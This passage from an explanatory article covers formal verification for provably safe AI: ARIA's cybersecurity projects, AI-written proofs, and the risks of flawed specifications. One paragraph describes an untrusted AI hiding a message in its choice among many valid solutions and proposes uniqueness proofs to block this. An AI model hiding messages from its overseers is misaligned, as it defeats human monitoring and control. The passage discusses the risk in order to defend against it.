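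The cybersecurity teams have to build security-critical software and prove its key properties under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million and said a separate team would try to break the software. The eight projects include work on containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

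The overview describes only one result in any detail, from a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses for verified AI. This is groundwork for the original goal of deploying an AI controller with a proven safety bound.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and expects AI coding agents to lower its cost. The first two premises are also easier to defend here. The model can let an attacker send any input, so it needs no theory of human behaviour, and "no program reads another program's memory" can be stated without defining harm. For the same reason, success in cybersecurity would be little evidence that the approach works for AI that advises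 or works among people. Even a verified login system does not stop an attacker from persuading an employee to hand over a password.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues argued that AI could take over the specialised work of writing proofs. They outlined a system that would translate mathematical texts into a formal language, try to prove the statements and learn from every proof a checker accepted. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research mathematics, and the best also complete most of the software proofs in VeruSAGE-Bench.

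This answers much of the objection about cost. As with other certificates, nobody has to trust the program that found the proof. But *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) stresses that the proof must be open to independent inspection. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is also harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

A safety guarantee differs from most mathematical theorems. A famous conjecture is often short, and specialists have studied its wording for years, whereas a theorem about an electricity grid would include the entire world model among its definitions. An AI may have written much of that model. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

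Powerful provers also make errors in those assumptions more dangerous. Someone proving by hand that the faulty driving controller is safe might notice that the proof works only because the obstacle always moves out of the way. An automatic search accepts any valid proof, including one that depends on the error. If the assumptions contradict each other, every safety claim follows from them, and a better prover is more likely to find a proof that uses the contradiction.

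A specification may also permit many solutions, so an untrusted AI could choose among them and perhaps hide a message in its choice. Supporters of the proposal suggest requiring a second proof that the solution is unique, so that the AI could only provide the solution or withhold it. However, few practical tasks have exactly one acceptable solution, so the specification would often need added requirements until only one remains.

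Proofs that are easy to produce can also help people find errors in the model. Engineers can have a prover search for a contradiction in the assumptions, or test whether the model allows things that should be possible, such as the robot reaching distance 1. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These checks can reveal that a model contradicts itself or the reviewers' expectations, but a model that omits a hazard no reviewer has thought of may still pass every check.
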